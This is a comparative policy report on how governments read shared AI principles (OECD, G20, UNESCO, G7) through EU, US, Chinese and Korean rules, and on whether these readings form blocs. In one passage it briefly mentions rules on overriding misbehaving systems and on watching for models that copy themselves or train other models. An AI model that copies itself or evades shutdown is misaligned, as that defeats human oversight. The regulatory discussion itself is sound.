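# How countries interpret shared AI principles, and whether they form blocs

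## The shared AI principles and what would count as a bloc

Since 2019, governments have negotiated a series of international statements on how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The statements closely resemble one another, and all favour AI that is transparent, fair and safe. Nearly every country has endorsed at least one. The same governments have since passed quite different laws, and they disagree about whom to buy from, whom to share research with and whom to keep out. Some observers see the world dividing into AI blocs, while others see no such clear division. Which view is right depends on what the shared texts commit governments to and what a group of countries must do to count as a bloc.

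### The texts and who stands behind them

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum in which 38 mostly wealthy countries compare and coordinate policy, produced the first agreed text. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems. AI should benefit people and the planet. It should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. People should be able to find out when they are dealing with an AI system and to challenge its results. Systems should be robust, secure and safe. The people who run them should answer for how they work. Five further recommendations are for governments, and range from funding research to retraining workers. Ministers revised the text in May 2024, largely because of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They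 added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that shows undesired behaviour.

Forty-two countries initially adopted the principles, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019). OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the European Union, at the time of the revision, and the OECD's undated overview of the principles gives the same number. Not all adherents are democracies. OECD records show that Saudi Arabia joined the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works through the OECD, in February 2026. New members of that group must adhere to the Recommendation, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

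The principles reached China, India and Russia through the G20, the forum of the largest economies, whose ministers met in Japan a few weeks after the OECD's decision. The G20 (2019) ministerial statement on trade and the digital economy includes the OECD's principles, nearly word for word, as an annex. The ministers declared support for the five principles but only took note of the recommendations on national policy, which in diplomatic usage means acknowledging a text without endorsing it. The annex does not provide for a list of adherents or any reporting, so it is hard to tell how firmly any member supports it today. It also keeps the 2019 wording, under which people adversely affected by a system should be able to challenge the outcome using plain information about the factors behind it. In 2024 the OECD's ministers qualified the duty to supply such information with the words "where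 feasible and useful", so governments that refer to "the OECD and G20 principles" as one thing are endorsing two slightly different texts.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has the widest membership of all. In November 2021, 193 states by UNESCO's count adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (published in 2022) by acclamation, meaning without a recorded vote. Despite this broad backing, the text is in places the most specific of the set. The states agreed that AI "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people by their behaviour.

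The United States took no part in that decision. It was absent from UNESCO for five years after President Trump's first-term withdrawal (Africanews, *US leaves UNESCO again*, 2025) and returned around mid-2023 (Michigan Public, 2025), well after the other governments had adopted the text. In July 2025, the second Trump administration announced that the country would leave again. The exit takes effect on 31 December 2026, and the United States remains a full member until then (Axios, *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes*, 2025), which leaves it a few weeks of membership as of early December 2026.

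The United States is leaving UNESCO mostly for reasons other than AI. *Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025) lists among the State Department's reasons UNESCO's admission of Palestine in 2011 and its "outsized focus" on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets on poverty, health and the environment. The second complaint seems inconsistent with US support for the OECD, G20 and G7 texts on AI, which all invoke the same goals. Leaving UNESCO does not necessarily mean objecting to its AI principles, but from January 2027 the United States will be outside the one text that nearly every other state has adopted.

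The most recent of the four comes from the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, and is named after Hiroshima, where its leaders met in 2023. In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), dated 30 October, the leaders welcomed two documents. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* sets out eleven principles, including testing systems before release, reporting incidents and guarding against theft. A code of conduct, which appears in the Hiroshima AI Process' *Documents of Achievement*, adds detail. Both are meant for the organisations that develop the most advanced systems, mainly companies, whereas the OECD and UNESCO texts also give governments a long list of tasks. In 2026 developers were filing reports under a second version of the Hiroshima process's reporting framework,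 which the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* analyses.

None of these texts is legally binding, unlike the Council of Europe's AI convention, which binds the states that ratify it. The OECD describes its recommendations as a political commitment and expects that adherents "will do their best to implement them". A government that falls short faces questions from its peers, but not legal action.

| | OECD, as revised in 2024 | G20, 2019 | UNESCO, 2021 | G7 Hiroshima texts, 2023 |
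|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | "not legally binding" | "non-binding" | "on a voluntary basis" | "voluntary guidance" (code of conduct) |
| How much transparency | "appropriate to the context" | "appropriate to the context" | "appropriate to the context and impact" | "sufficient transparency" |
| Limit on risk | no "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" | no "unreasonable safety risk" | avoid "unwanted harms" | no "unreasonable risks" |
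| Democracy | "democratic values" | "democratic values" | "democratic governance" | "democratic values" |
| Human role | "human agency and oversight" | "human determination" | "human oversight" | no separate principle |

### What the wording leaves open

Governments broadly agree on what an AI system is, more so than the table suggests. The European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use the OECD's definition in their laws or guidance, according to the OECD. UNESCO declined to set a single definition, reasoning that it would have to change with the technology. Governments disagree more about what the adjectives in the principles mean.

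Three of the four texts qualify the duty of transparency with the phrase "appropriate to the context". Two tax offices could buy the same software to pick out suspicious returns and both cite this principle, even if one published the factors the software uses and the other kept them secret to avoid helping fraudsters. The second office could also cite UNESCO's members, who accepted that transparency may have to give way to privacy, safety or security. The drafters named nobody to decide how much secrecy a given context justifies, and in practice each government decides for itself.

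"Unreasonable" works the same way for safety. Suppose a driverless bus causes half as many deaths per kilometre as human drivers do. The text lets regulators choose the comparison, so one who compares the bus with human drivers will call the risk reasonable, while one who compares it with trains may not.

China and Russia accepted the phrase "democratic values" in 2019 as G20 members, although it looks like the phrase most likely to divide the signatories. The list that follows it helps to explain how they could. The list includes freedom, dignity, privacy, equality, fairness, social justice and labour rights, but not elections, competing parties or a free press, so a one-party state can accept it without conceding anything about how it is governed. The OECD's 2024 revision added freedom of expression, which would be harder for such a state to accept, but the G20 annex does not include it.

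Human oversight can be interpreted just as loosely. In the UNESCO text it covers "inclusive public oversight" as well as oversight by individuals, so a yearly parliamentary inquiry could count, as could an operator who can shut the system down. UNESCO's members also agreed that people should make life-and-death decisions, but only "as a rule".

Even the ban on mass surveillance is less firm than it sounds, because the paragraph that contains it defines neither "mass" nor "surveillance". When UNESCO's members adopted it, Global Issues' *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that some of them were already using AI for this kind of surveillance. Those governments may have signed in bad faith, or they may regard their own cameras as ordinary policing and think the ban applies only to others. The signature looks the same in either case, so we can learn little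 about what governments will do by counting signatures.

The G7 governments left the wording loose deliberately. They are close partners and could have written something tighter, but they chose to state openly that "different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches" to carrying out the G7 principles. They knew that they could not have had a common text without this looseness.

### From a principle to a bloc

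This report distinguishes four terms. An AI *principle* is a general value that governments have agreed AI should respect, such as transparency. A *reading* is what one government takes that principle to require in practice, as its laws, standards and conduct show. The two tax offices above share a principle but differ in their readings. A *cluster* is a set of countries that resemble one another on some measure, whether or not they interact. A *bloc* is a cluster whose members act as a group.

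That last definition yields three tests. Members of a bloc must resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders, act together, and treat outsiders differently from the way they treat each other.

A hypothetical case shows that the tests can give very different results. Ten countries share a continent, and a researcher scores each from 0 to 10 on how much a bank must explain to a customer whom an algorithm has refused a loan. Arden and Belmar score 8, Corvia and Dorn score 9, and the other six score between 2 and 4. The first four countries' scores are within one point of each other and at least four points above any of the others, so on this measure they easily pass the first test.

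The researcher then looks at how the four came to be alike. Arden and Belmar extended an old consumer-credit law, while Corvia and Dorn were reacting to separate banking scandals. Their officials have never met to discuss AI, and the four split two against two on the last AI resolution at the United Nations, so they fail the second test. They also fail the third, because a bank from any of the other six countries gets a licence in Arden on the same terms as a bank from Belmar. The four are therefore a cluster. They would start to look like a bloc if they set up a joint inspectorate and told their diplomats to agree on a position before each vote. They would become one if they also accepted each other's inspections while requiring banks from outside the group to pass a second inspection.

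The first test, resemblance, depends on the measure. Countries with similar privacy laws may differ widely in their military policy or their access to advanced chips, so anyone who claims to have found a bloc has to name the measure. On the second test, common action, two governments may vote the same way for unrelated reasons. Better evidence would be that they settled their position beforehand, or that a member gave something up for the sake of the group. A strict rule that applies equally to everyone does not meet the third test, even when foreign companies find it harder to comply.

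The OECD's adherents are a useful test case. They act together to some extent, since they revised their text jointly and many of them work through the Global Partnership. Outsiders face a low barrier, since the OECD's rules require a country that wants to join the Partnership to adhere to the principles, show a record of promoting responsible AI and pay €20,000 a year. But the Recommendation invites every non-adherent to sign up, so the adherents hardly treat other countries as outsiders. Whether the adherents resemble one another depends on how each interprets the principles, which can't be determined from their common text.

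In AI research, *alignment* means making AI systems pursue what people intend and value. Writers on diplomacy use the same word for countries that take the same side. The two senses have little to do with each other, since two governments could side with each other on every vote and still both deploy systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Here "alignment" always has the technical sense, and "side with" describes the diplomatic one. The shared texts briefly address the technical problem. The OECD principles include a clause on overriding systems that show undesired behaviour, and under the code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process, developers should watch for models that copy themselves or train other models.

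There are three competing views of the pattern that countries' different readings of the principles have produced. The first is that values create blocs, with democracies and autocracies reading the principles in light of their political systems and forming opposing camps. The second is that chips and power create blocs, as countries group around whoever controls the hardware. Examples include Pax Silica, the US-led grouping on AI supply chains, and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), launched at China's initiative in July 2026. The third is that there are no firm blocs, because most countries choose different partners for different purposes and belong to several overlapping groups.

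## How one principle comes to mean different things

Principles such as transparency and safety are too general for a company to follow until someone turns them into specific rules. Those rules depend on the local language, existing laws, the office assigned to write them, the harm its officials fear most, and what action they can take against companies that ignore them. Two governments that endorse the same wording can end up with different rules if they differ on any of these points.

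### From an agreed word to a rule

Differences in interpretation start with the loose wording of the shared texts. *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) describes the OECD's principles as "high-level by design".

Translation can also change what a principle means. English speakers distinguish safety, which mostly concerns accidents, from security, which mostly concerns attackers. Chinese speakers use *anquan* for both, so an official in Beijing with orders to make AI "safe" can reasonably take the word to mean national security. But language alone determines little about how a country applies a principle. German speakers also have a single word, *Sicherheit*, and Germany applies the same EU regulation as English-speaking Ireland.

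Legal traditions also give similar duties different names, so Fritz and Giardini (2024), in *Handbook for the Mapping of AI Rules*, had to build a common terminology before they could compare countries. Conversely, *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) points out that the United Kingdom and the European Union both use the term "AI regulation", although the EU's rules carry financial penalties and the British framework of 2023 contains no binding requirements.

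Officials prefer to build on law they already have. AI rules draw on ten existing fields, including data protection, consumer protection, content moderation and labour law (Fritz and Giardini, 2024, *Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle*). The EU's AI Act draws heavily on product-safety law. Its definitions, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, include "recall" and "CE marking", terms familiar to manufacturers of toys and lifts.

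The choice of office matters because each one has its own tools. China's rules for generative AI came from seven government bodies led by the Cyberspace Administration, which already policed what people publish online. In Washington, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending, wrote the guidance on the values of AI models, so it takes the form of contract terms. The EU relies on market authorities and the Commission, but only its Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025).

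Rule-makers also start from different fears. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, justifies the law with the case of someone who may have lost a job or a public benefit unfairly and can't find out why. Trump (2025), in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, complains about a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures users asked for. Both complaints are about fairness, but they call for nearly opposite remedies. A developer who adjusts a model so that its pictures of doctors include more women may be correcting a bias in the training data, but Trump's order treats "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as bias.

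Enforcement comes last and can undo much of what came before. The EU had planned to apply its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, from August 2026. Companies were meant to rely on technical standards that spelled out the requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard only in October 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July, amended the Act so that most high-risk rules start in December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products start in August 2028. Until the high-risk rules apply, job applicants in the EU have the principle but not the legal requirements that would put it into practice.

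| Text | Whom it binds | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026 | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | In force. Most bans since February 2025, transparency rules since August 2026, high-risk rules from December 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14319 and OMB's memo M-26-04 | Federal agencies, and through contracts their suppliers | In use. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it |
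| China's Interim Measures for generative AI services | Companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China | Binding. Took effect in August 2023 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies that develop AI or offer AI products and services | Binding. Took effect in January 2026 |

### Transparency: who must learn what

The EU's rules give different people different information. The European Commission's *Article 50*, which gives the text as it stood in late July 2026, requires that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person. Companies whose systems generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output so that software can detect that it is AI-generated. Systems that were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this marking rule. A shop that uses AI to guess its customers'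 moods must tell them so. People who publish deepfakes must disclose them. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

Most of these duties do not apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime, though a system through which the public reports crimes must still identify itself. The drafters therefore specified fairly exactly what "appropriate to the context" means. Few other governments would have to accept their interpretation, and a country with a different level of trust in its police could choose different exceptions and cite the same OECD principle.

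The US order of July 2025 treats transparency mainly as a seller's duty to a buyer. It applies when federal agencies buy large language models, which generate text in response to users' prompts. The OMB memo that carries out the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a channel through which users can report bad outputs. Agencies may also ask for the instructions that the developer gives the model in advance, the results of bias tests, and the kinds of output that filters block. These requirements don't oblige anyone to tell members of the public when a machine is answering them.

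The memo's further questions include one about changes a company made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government. A company that altered a model to satisfy EU law might have to report this to a US agency as possible evidence of slant, and the wording is broad enough to cover California law too. The agency would then treat the EU's reading of a principle as a reason for closer inspection.

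China's rules require companies to inform the regulator as well as users. Its regulation on recommendation algorithms, in effect since March 2022, requires platforms to tell users that an algorithm is choosing content for them and to publish the basic principles on which it works. Services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must also file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. The 2023 measures extended the filing duty to generative AI. Chinese users therefore get some of the same information as Europeans, but the state gets more than users do from the services with the most political influence.

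South Korea's act is closer to the European model. Companies must tell users in advance when a product uses generative AI or AI that the act classes as "high-impact", and they must label generated content. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is small for a large company, so the Korean duty may matter less in practice than similar wording in EU law.

*AI Transparency and Explainability* (Giardini and Fischer, 2024) sorts transparency rules into marks attached to AI output, information that companies must disclose without being asked, and rights to ask for information. A citizen who suspects that an algorithm has treated her unfairly would benefit most from a right to ask, while a newspaper reader trying to recognise a fake photograph needs a mark. A government that provides only one of these has still implemented transparency, so knowing that a country "requires transparency"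 reveals very little about its rules.

### Safety: whose safety

The EU Act protects people first as individuals. The European Commission's *Article 1* lists health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter among the things the law should protect. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" includes a single person's death, serious harm to someone's health, and a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights. On this reading, an AI system that illegally rejects women's loan applications has caused a safety incident, even though nobody is hurt.

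For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act also covers "systemic risk", a wider concern that includes harm to public health, public security or society as a whole. The Act mostly leaves out the state's own safety, because it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. OMB's memo also exempts national security systems. Human control of weapons therefore falls under separate policies in both Europe and the United States, and close allies disagree about it.

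The Chinese measures put the state first. Article 4 bars generative AI services from producing content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the country's image or undermines national unity and social stability. Further down, the article also protects individuals by prohibiting discrimination and safeguarding people's health, privacy and reputation. But a chatbot's criticism of the government may be a serious safety problem for a Chinese regulator, while it is not a safety problem for a European one.

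American federal policy has changed with the presidency. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to share safety test results for powerful models that could threaten national security, the economy or public health. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The procurement memo mentions safety filters mainly as something agencies may want to know about, since a filter that stops a model from answering could reflect a political judgement. A European official might see the same filter as a sign that the company takes its duties seriously.

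California and EU rules both serve the principle that AI should pose no unreasonable risk, but they set different thresholds for harm. A California law of September 2025 requires large developers to plan for "catastrophic risk", defined as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The EU's definition of a serious incident starts at one person. An error in a medical system that killed three patients would meet the European definition but fall far short of the Californian one. South Korea's strictest safety duties apply to systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whatever harm they have caused.

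India and many governments of the Global South focus on who gets access to the most advanced models and on what terms, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026). In a country with too few doctors, a diagnostic system that makes occasional mistakes may be safer than no system. A rule that keeps such a system off the market for further testing protects patients better in countries with good hospitals than in countries without them.

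### Human values in what a model says

The three largest powers differ most clearly over the values that a model should express. Article 4 of the Chinese measures requires providers and users of generative AI to uphold the "core socialist values". The Communist Party's official list has twelve: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. Several of these also appear in the OECD principles, and the difference lies mainly in who interprets them. A Chinese company can't defend an answer about multi-party elections by pointing out that democracy is on the list, because the Communist Party decides what the word means.

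The American order sets two conditions for the models that agencies buy. Models must be "truth-seeking", which includes historical accuracy and openness about uncertainty, and they must show "ideological neutrality". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. The order names one ideology, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as its example of dogma. When OMB restated the principle in December 2025, it left out the words "such as DEI", so its version sounds more even-handed than the order. But the order remains in force, and suppliers who want to know what officials mean will presumably read both.

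The order is also milder than its title suggests. It covers only what the government buys, and says that Washington "should be hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. Vendors can meet the neutrality condition by disclosing the model's instructions, specifications or test results, so even a company whose model leans one way may be able to comply. If the company doesn't correct a breach, the agency can end the contract and charge it for removing the model. A company that rejects these terms can still sell to everyone else in the country, whereas one that rejects the Chinese terms can't legally offer its service to the Chinese public.

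The main objection to the American terms is that nobody has said how to measure neutrality. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and three other advocacy groups (EPIC 2026) wrote in August that terms such as "objectivity" were too poorly defined for developers to implement. They were commenting on a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government. The draft would have let officials test models against the government's own benchmarks, and the groups warned that a future administration could use this to press companies into adopting its views. The criticism is hard to dismiss because "neutral" might mean giving both parties' arguments equal space, following the weight of the evidence or declining to answer, and a model can't do all of these when one party's claim is false.

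Federal agencies have nevertheless started to apply the principles. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions to its purchasing staff in May, and Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon did so in October. GSA has since settled the wording of its clause. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency issued the clause before formal rulemaking, and Robles (2026) reports in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that it took effect on 19 October.

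The EU mostly tries to protect values by limiting what people do with AI. The nine practices it bans include social scoring, emotion recognition in schools and workplaces, and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. UNESCO's members agreed in 2021 that AI should not be used for social scoring, and the EU countries among them have since made that enforceable law. Only the newest ban, which took effect in December 2026, is mainly about generated content, and it covers sexual images of children and of people who have not consented. The AI Act does not specify which opinions are correct. Fundamental rights do limit how models behave, because developers of the most capable models must consider whether their models could damage those rights on a large scale, but the developers choose how to respond.

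Suppose a student asks three versions of the same model about a massacre that her government denies. In China, the provider must ensure the answer does not harm the national image or social stability. A US agency would want an accurate account that states any uncertainty. The AI Act requires a European provider to make clear that a machine wrote the answer, but does not specify what the answer should be. All three governments can describe their rules as respect for human values, so a shared text on this point has almost no practical content.

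### Eleven rulebooks, paragraph by paragraph

A few striking examples may not be representative, so a count is useful. In 2024, Digital Policy Alert, the monitoring project for which Fritz and Giardini work, compared eleven AI rulebooks from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea and the United States. The researchers read each rulebook paragraph by paragraph and tagged every provision with the kind of requirement it imposed, such as a duty to label output or to keep technical documents. They then assigned each kind of requirement to one of the OECD's five principles to calculate what share of a jurisdiction's requirements served each principle.

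| OECD principle | Where it has the most weight | Share of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | EU; also prominent in the United States | over 40% in the EU, over 30% in the United States |
| Human rights and fairness | China | over 30% |
| Safety | Similar everywhere | about 20% |
| Transparency | Outside the EU, the United States and China | over 25% |
| Inclusive growth | United States | slightly over 10% |

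China gave the most weight to the OECD principle on human rights and fairness. The principle is broad and includes privacy and non-discrimination, on which Chinese regulators have written many rules. Fritz and Giardini also found that the United States gave this principle more weight than most, so China and the United States resembled each other on it more than either resembled the EU. Safety had a similar share everywhere, but the legal texts show that governments disagree about whose safety they mean. The shares measure how much attention a principle gets, not how a government interprets it.

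The researchers identified 74 kinds of requirement, which appeared 744 times in the rulebooks. Only data protection, non-discrimination and the disclosure of technical documents appeared in all seven jurisdictions. More than a third of the kinds appeared in only one or two.

Giardini and Fritz (2024) describe three layers of divergence in *The Anatomy of AI Rules*. Governments give the principles different weight, choose different requirements to pursue the same principle, and fill in the details of the same requirement differently. Non-discrimination illustrates the second layer, since some governments let people contest a discriminatory decision while others prohibit discriminatory systems. Watermarks illustrate the third. Countries that all require them disagree about which kinds of content need one, so a company that labels its videos for one market may also have to label text for another.

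This method counts a sweeping ban the same as a minor paperwork duty. Giardini and Fischer acknowledge that the rulebooks also differ in legal force. China's three were binding regulations, while the American ones were Biden's executive order, a White House "blueprint" for an AI bill of rights and a voluntary framework for managing risk. The order has since been revoked, so the American figures reflect a previous government's priorities. The EU has also amended its Act. The 2024 shares are therefore out of date, but the three layers probably still exist, since nothing in the newer rules suggests that governments have moved towards common requirements.

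In an earlier study, *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) searched 100 sets of AI principles from 29 countries for words such as "transparency", "fairness" and "safety". Transparency came up most often, and they considered eleven ideas common enough to call global. But the search would count "transparency" the same way whether a country informs its citizens or only its regulator. They also collected 121 examples of principles in use, including 28 pieces of software and 26 sets of guidelines, but only 20 laws or regulations. Governments agreed on the words, so researchers who count words find agreement even though legal duties vary from country to country.

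Du's doctoral dissertation, *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), uses a method that falls between these. Du counted references to regulatory approaches in official documents from 2017 to 2024 and found that 37.9% of China's were to binding legislation, which Du calls an overwhelming emphasis. The figure is weak evidence about enforcement, since a document can mention a law many times without anyone applying it, but it fits the difference between the Chinese and American rulebooks in the Digital Policy Alert study.

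### Disagreement about what AI is

Besides differing in values and legal habits, countries may interpret a principle differently because they have different ideas of what AI is. Foreign Policy's *Governments Can't Agree on What AI Actually Is* (2026) argues that joint action has been so weak partly because people hold different beliefs about the technology. Some use "AI" to mean chatbots, others superintelligent machines, and others ordinary software that finds patterns in data. The article cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare this to a debate about "vehicles" in which some people mean cars and others mean any form of transport. Negotiators who define AI this differently could agree on the wording of a principle and then be surprised by each other's laws.

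The widespread use of the OECD's definition reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Carnegie Endowment (2022) warned that subtle differences in definition can greatly affect what policymakers regulate. Even a shared definition needs interpretation, and the Commission tells regulators not to apply the EU's version "mechanically" but to look at each system's characteristics. A bank's decades-old scoring formula could count as AI in one country but not in another, even if both use the same definition.

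According to the article, disagreement about the future matters more. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to have a "nontrivial but modest" effect on the economy, spread over decades. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects it to transform nearly everything within a short time. An official who shares Acemoglu's view will reasonably concentrate on biased hiring software and faulty medical devices. One who shares Amodei's will want to test the most powerful models before release and may regard hiring software as a distraction. Both officials would say they are implementing the safety principle, and they could hold the same values.

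This account is plausible, but Acemoglu and Amodei are individuals, not governments. Showing that beliefs drive national differences would require evidence that ministries hold different forecasts and base their rules on them. Governments also hedge between forecasts. The EU regulates software that sorts job applications and the most capable general-purpose models in the same Act, so its legislators evidently did not rely on one forecast. Beliefs may also follow interests, since a country with leading AI companies has reasons to consider the dangers exaggerated, while a country without any has reasons to take the dangers seriously.

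### How much is about values and how much about facts

One way to separate the two is to ask which rules would converge if all governments had the same conclusive evidence. No study has measured this, so any answer is a judgement. The legal texts suggest that convergence would vary a good deal from one principle to another.

Evidence would help least in resolving disagreements about the values that models express. No experiment could lead the Cyberspace Administration and a European court to agree on what a chatbot may say about one-party rule. Evidence could help somewhat more in the American case, where EPIC and its partners call the neutrality requirement technically infeasible. Researchers could at least test whether a model can treat opposing political views consistently, but they could not settle whether a generated picture of doctors should reflect the profession as it is or as it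 might be.

Safety depends more on facts. If everyone knew how likely a model was to help someone build a biological weapon, governments with very different political systems would have similar reasons to prevent it. GCSP reports that the major powers are "beginning to agree" on the most catastrophic risks, which is consistent with this. That agreement would not extend to content that threatens a ruling party, which the Chinese measures also treat as a danger.

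Much of the difference between countries' transparency rules seems to come from their existing laws and institutions, rather than from their values or their view of the facts. One government gives people rights over their data because it already had a data-protection authority, while another relies on consumer law because its courts are familiar with it. Their officials might agree on every question about ethics and technology and still write incompatible rules. These differences should be the easiest to resolve, because a government can accept another's paperwork without giving up anything it believes in. Until they are resolved, it is expensive for a company to comply with both sets of rules.

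The American reversal shows why none of these readings should be treated as a fixed national trait. In 2022, the White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights called on developers to take proactive steps against algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems for equity. In 2025, an executive order listed "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that models should not incorporate. Between the two documents, voters elected a different president, while American culture, the US constitution and the basic facts about bias in AI systems hardly changed.

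## The view that values divide countries into blocs

The American reversal counts against the view that political values decide how a country reads the shared principles, since a single election changed the country's reading. People who hold this view reply that elections change a country's approach only within limits set by its institutions. They argue that a country's courts, markets and parties give it a characteristic way of governing technology. They say the most powerful countries spread their approaches abroad, and other governments adopt whichever suits their own political system.

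Some of them count three camps, led by the United States, the EU and China. Others count two, democracies and autocracies.

### Three models of governing technology

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, set out the best-known version of the three-model account in her book *Digital Empires* (2023) and in an essay drawn from it, *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*. She argues that Americans govern technology mainly through markets, prize free speech and innovation, and distrust officials who interfere with either. China's government uses technology to make the country richer and stronger while controlling what citizens say to each other. The EU starts from fundamental rights, such as privacy and dignity, and regulates companies to protect them. In an extract published by ProMarket, *Digital Empires* (2024), she calls the three models "varieties of digital capitalism",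 which differ in how they relate markets, the state and rights.

The rules on what AI models may output mostly fit Bradford's labels, closely enough that someone who knew only the labels could probably have guessed which government wrote which text. China's rules refer to socialist values, the EU's refer to fundamental rights, and the American ones barely regulate private sales.

Mok's *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) keeps the three-power framing because these powers "continue to set the pace", even though others have gained influence. De Roucy-Rochegonde's *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?* (2025), a report for the French think tank Ifri, also divides the field into the United States, China and Europe, and calls them "blocs", in quotation marks. It does not use Bradford's labels, and most of the differences it describes are in method. The EU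 wrote one law that sorts AI systems by risk. Chinese regulators took one application at a time, starting with recommendation algorithms and later covering deepfakes. The Biden administration relied on guidance, companies' voluntary commitments and an executive order. De Roucy-Rochegonde adds that each of the three wants rules that suit its national ambitions and might also slow its competitors. Ifri's division into three blocs therefore does not depend on the view that values created them.

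### How a model spreads

Three powers with different laws would form three blocs only if other countries aligned with them. Bradford thinks they do because each power exports its model, though by different means.

The United States exports its values through its companies. WhatsApp alone has two billion users in 180 countries, and she argues that such products carry American assumptions about speech and markets. From Clinton to Obama, American presidents also pressed other governments not to regulate or censor the internet.

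China exports infrastructure through the Digital Silk Road, a programme under which its firms build 5G networks, data centres and surveillance systems across Asia, Africa and Latin America. New equipment has to work with what is already there, so a country that buys Chinese equipment once tends to do so again, and Chinese technical standards come with the hardware. Cheap loans also help China win contracts. Bradford cites a loan of nearly $125 million to Pakistan, on which a Chinese state bank gave up most of its interest. In return, Pakistan picked Huawei to supply its 5G network without asking for other bids.

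The EU exports its regulation in two ways. Companies that want to sell in Europe often find it simpler to follow European rules everywhere, which Bradford calls the "Brussels Effect". Meta, for example, extended the protections of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, to 2.2 billion users around the world before the law took effect. Legislatures elsewhere also copy the text of EU laws. Nearly 150 countries had privacy laws by 2023, most of them similar to the EU's. Bradford thought the AI Act might also have a Brussels Effect, because a developer who had trained a model on European data would have to retrain it without that data to escape the Act elsewhere.

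Values matter mainly at the last step, when other governments choose a model. She argues that many democracies find the American model "too permissive" and the Chinese one "too oppressive", so they turn to the European one. Authoritarian governments turn to China, partly because it sells the surveillance tools they want.

But money and convenience explain much of the same evidence. Pakistan got a cheap loan. Malaysia's former prime minister Mahathir Mohamad dismissed American warnings about Huawei by asking what there was to spy on in his country. Meta had business reasons for running one privacy policy instead of several. De Roucy-Rochegonde lists China among the countries that took measures directly inspired by the GDPR, so a law that supposedly expresses European values also appealed to a government unlikely to share them. A government that turned down the cheaper or easier option because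 of the political system behind it would be better evidence that values divide countries.

### Democracies against autocracies

Bradford expects the three models to become two camps. She thinks the American model is losing its appeal even at home, so the United States must either side with the EU or accept China's growing influence. She groups Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, New Zealand and the United Kingdom with the United States and the EU as "techno-democracies".

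American leaders have said similar things. President Biden often described the world as a contest between democracy and autocracy. In April 2022 his government and 60 partner countries issued a Declaration for the Future of the Internet, which pledges to use digital technology to promote "connectivity, democracy, peace, the rule of law" and human rights. De Roucy-Rochegonde quotes the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer as saying a year later that the United States must not let China "lead on innovation or write the rules of the road" for AI, though an American could think so for commercial reasons as easily as for democratic ones.

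Such statements are also weak evidence because some of the people who make them may profit from the story they tell, even if it is true. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews the academic and policy literature that compares today's rivalry between the United States and China to the Cold War. It finds that the comparison comes in large part from officials and pundits who treat AI as a matter of national security. Critics of the comparison say it exaggerates what Chinese AI can do and serves the commercial interests of technology firms and defence contractors.

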